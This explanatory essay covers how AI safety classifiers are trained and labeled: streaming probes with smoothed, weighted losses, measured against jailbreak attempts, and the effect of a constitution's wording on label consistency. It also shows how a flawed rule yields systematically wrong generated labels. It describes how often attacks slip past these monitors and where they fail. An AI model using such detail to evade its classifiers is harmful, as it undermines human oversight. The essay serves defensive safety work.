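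A classifier that can stop a reply partway must make a prediction at every token, but its training label describes the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. Every token of that opening is then labeled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary cross-entropy trains the classifier to assign the opening a 50% probability of harm.

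For their probes, Cunningham and colleagues made two changes in 2026 to deal with these noisy token labels. Logit smoothing averages the probe's raw scores, called logits, over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't make a whole conversation look harmful. The weighted loss then gives most weight to the positions where the probe sees the most harm. If *z* is the smoothed score at a position, its weight is

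exp(*z*) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

Take a conversation with only three positions, where the probe's scores are −3, 0 and 3:

| | Start | Middle | End | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 5% | 50% | 95% | | |
| Weight | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% | | |
| Loss if the label is "harmful" | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 1.26 | 0.09 |
| Loss if the label is "harmless" | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 1.26 | 2.93 |

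Treating the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless barely increases the probe's loss, but in a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm at the end dominates the loss. This suits a system in which a single flag blocks the rest of the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. They set each probe's threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Each change alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together reduced it most. The combination also did better than the 2025 system's approach, which gradually switched during training from each token's own score to the highest score so far. A window of about 16 tokens worked best.

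The best probe used every layer, and about 1.4% of attacks got past it. It nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

Both changes assume that the label on the whole conversation is correct. Suppose the three-position conversation is harmful but is labeled harmless. The weighted loss then penalizes the probe's correct detection more than twice as heavily as a plain average would (2.93 against 1.26). OpenAI's confidence loss instead reduces the influence of labels that contradict the student's confident predictions. A developer who uses the weighted loss therefore has more reason to look for harmful conversations labeled harmless under the generator's rules.

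### How the wording of a rule changes the labels

A written policy can also guide a model that labels existing conversations. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) at Cisco wrote a long constitution for each category of harm. The one for harassment has over 300 lines, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. They state that small differences in definition can change how often a system flags content by a factor of ten. Their experiments measured how often two sets of labels disagreed, rather than how often content was flagged.

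In one experiment, GPT-5.4 labelled the same 392 conversations from HarmBench under six definitions, including four that other organisations had published. For non-violent crime, labels from different definitions differed on 21% to 59% of the conversations. For hate speech, which most of the definitions describe in similar terms, the labels differed on at most 2%. The model and the conversations were the same, so the wording of the definitions caused most or all of the differences.

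Berlin and Swanda also had different models label ordinary ChatGPT conversations under the same definition. With a one-paragraph definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47 of every 1,000 conversations about whether harassing content was present, so at least one of them must have flagged 24 or more per 1,000. Cisco estimated the rate of harassment in real traffic at about 9 per 1,000. With the full constitution, the two models disagreed on 1.5 per 1,000. The largest improvement for any pair of models was 57-fold.

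Part of this improvement may come from flagging less, since two models that rarely flag anything will rarely disagree. Under the harassment constitution, a conversation is flagged only when every required element is clearly present, and in one harassment sample only 16 conversations qualified.

Human annotators applied the same document less consistently than the models did. On non-violent crime, three people were not unanimous on 30% of the HarmBench conversations, compared with 8% for three models. For example, the constitution lists piracy as a crime, but three of four annotators did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free. There were about 100 similar cases.

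### When the rule itself is wrong

A model that consistently follows a written rule also repeats the rule's mistakes. Cisco's first harassment constitution made an exception for political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, labels based on it missed 26 conversations, 65% of those that counted as harassment. Seventeen of the 26 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. After several rounds of narrow corrections to the constitution, the miss rate fell to 48% and F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

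A teacher that misjudges some requests of a certain kind may label others correctly, and the student can learn from those. But a wrong rule mislabels every text it covers, however capable the model that applies it. If Anthropic's method used Cisco's original exception, the generator could write thousands of requests for invented claims about politicians and label them all harmless. Generating more data would add more wrong labels. A second model that checked the labels against the same rules would approve them, and a test set written from those rules would count the same mistake as correct.

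An error in a rule is easy to correct once someone finds it, because the developer can change the rule and generate the examples again. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding harmless categories for requests that a previous classifier had wrongly refused. To find such errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the rules, such as user complaints, successful attacks or expert judgement. Cisco used disagreement between models to find unclear passages, but this method can miss a rule that is clear and wrong, because the models may agree on how to apply it.

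### How this differs from learning from a weak teacher

Unlike the labels in weak-to-strong training, Anthropic's labels come from a capable model. In the 2025 cost study, for example, Claude 3.5 models wrote the training data for classifiers built from the older Claude 3 Sonnet family. Many label errors probably come from the rules and the instructions to the generator, so a better generator wouldn't necessarily remove them. PGR doesn't fit this case well because the generator writes texts on request and doesn't classify the test items, so its accuracy on them can't be measured.

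No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of label errors on Constitutional Classifiers. Such a comparison would require training the same classifier twice on the same texts, once with the generated labels and once with labels that people had checked and corrected. The robustness and refusal figures can't replace this comparison because the systems also differ in design, underlying models and thresholds.

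For their 2026 probes, Cunningham and colleagues compared the generator's hard labels with soft labels from an existing Constitutional Classifier. The probes performed similarly with either set. But the classifier had also learned from generated data, so both sets of labels could contain the same structured errors.

The closest comparison is *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), which had GPT-5-mini write 1,000 training examples for each of several company policies, such as never revealing an employee's location. As in Anthropic's method, the model wrote each example to match a label chosen in advance. Another copy of the model then argued to two judges that the label was correct. If either judge didn't accept the label, the first copy revised the example and tried again, up to a fixed limit.

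A model trained on the verified examples was 85% accurate on a test set drawn from human-curated data. Without verification, accuracy was 58%. It was 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples, so revision alone did not help. Mazza and Levi attribute the gap to label noise. If so, the errors must have been either very common or followed a pattern, since a moderate share of randomly flipped labels usually does little harm to a student model.

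But verification changed the texts as well as removing bad labels, so the 27-point difference doesn't measure label errors alone. The generated texts were also meant to be borderline cases, where mistakes are most likely. A developer who generates mostly clear examples of harm would probably gain less from the same check.
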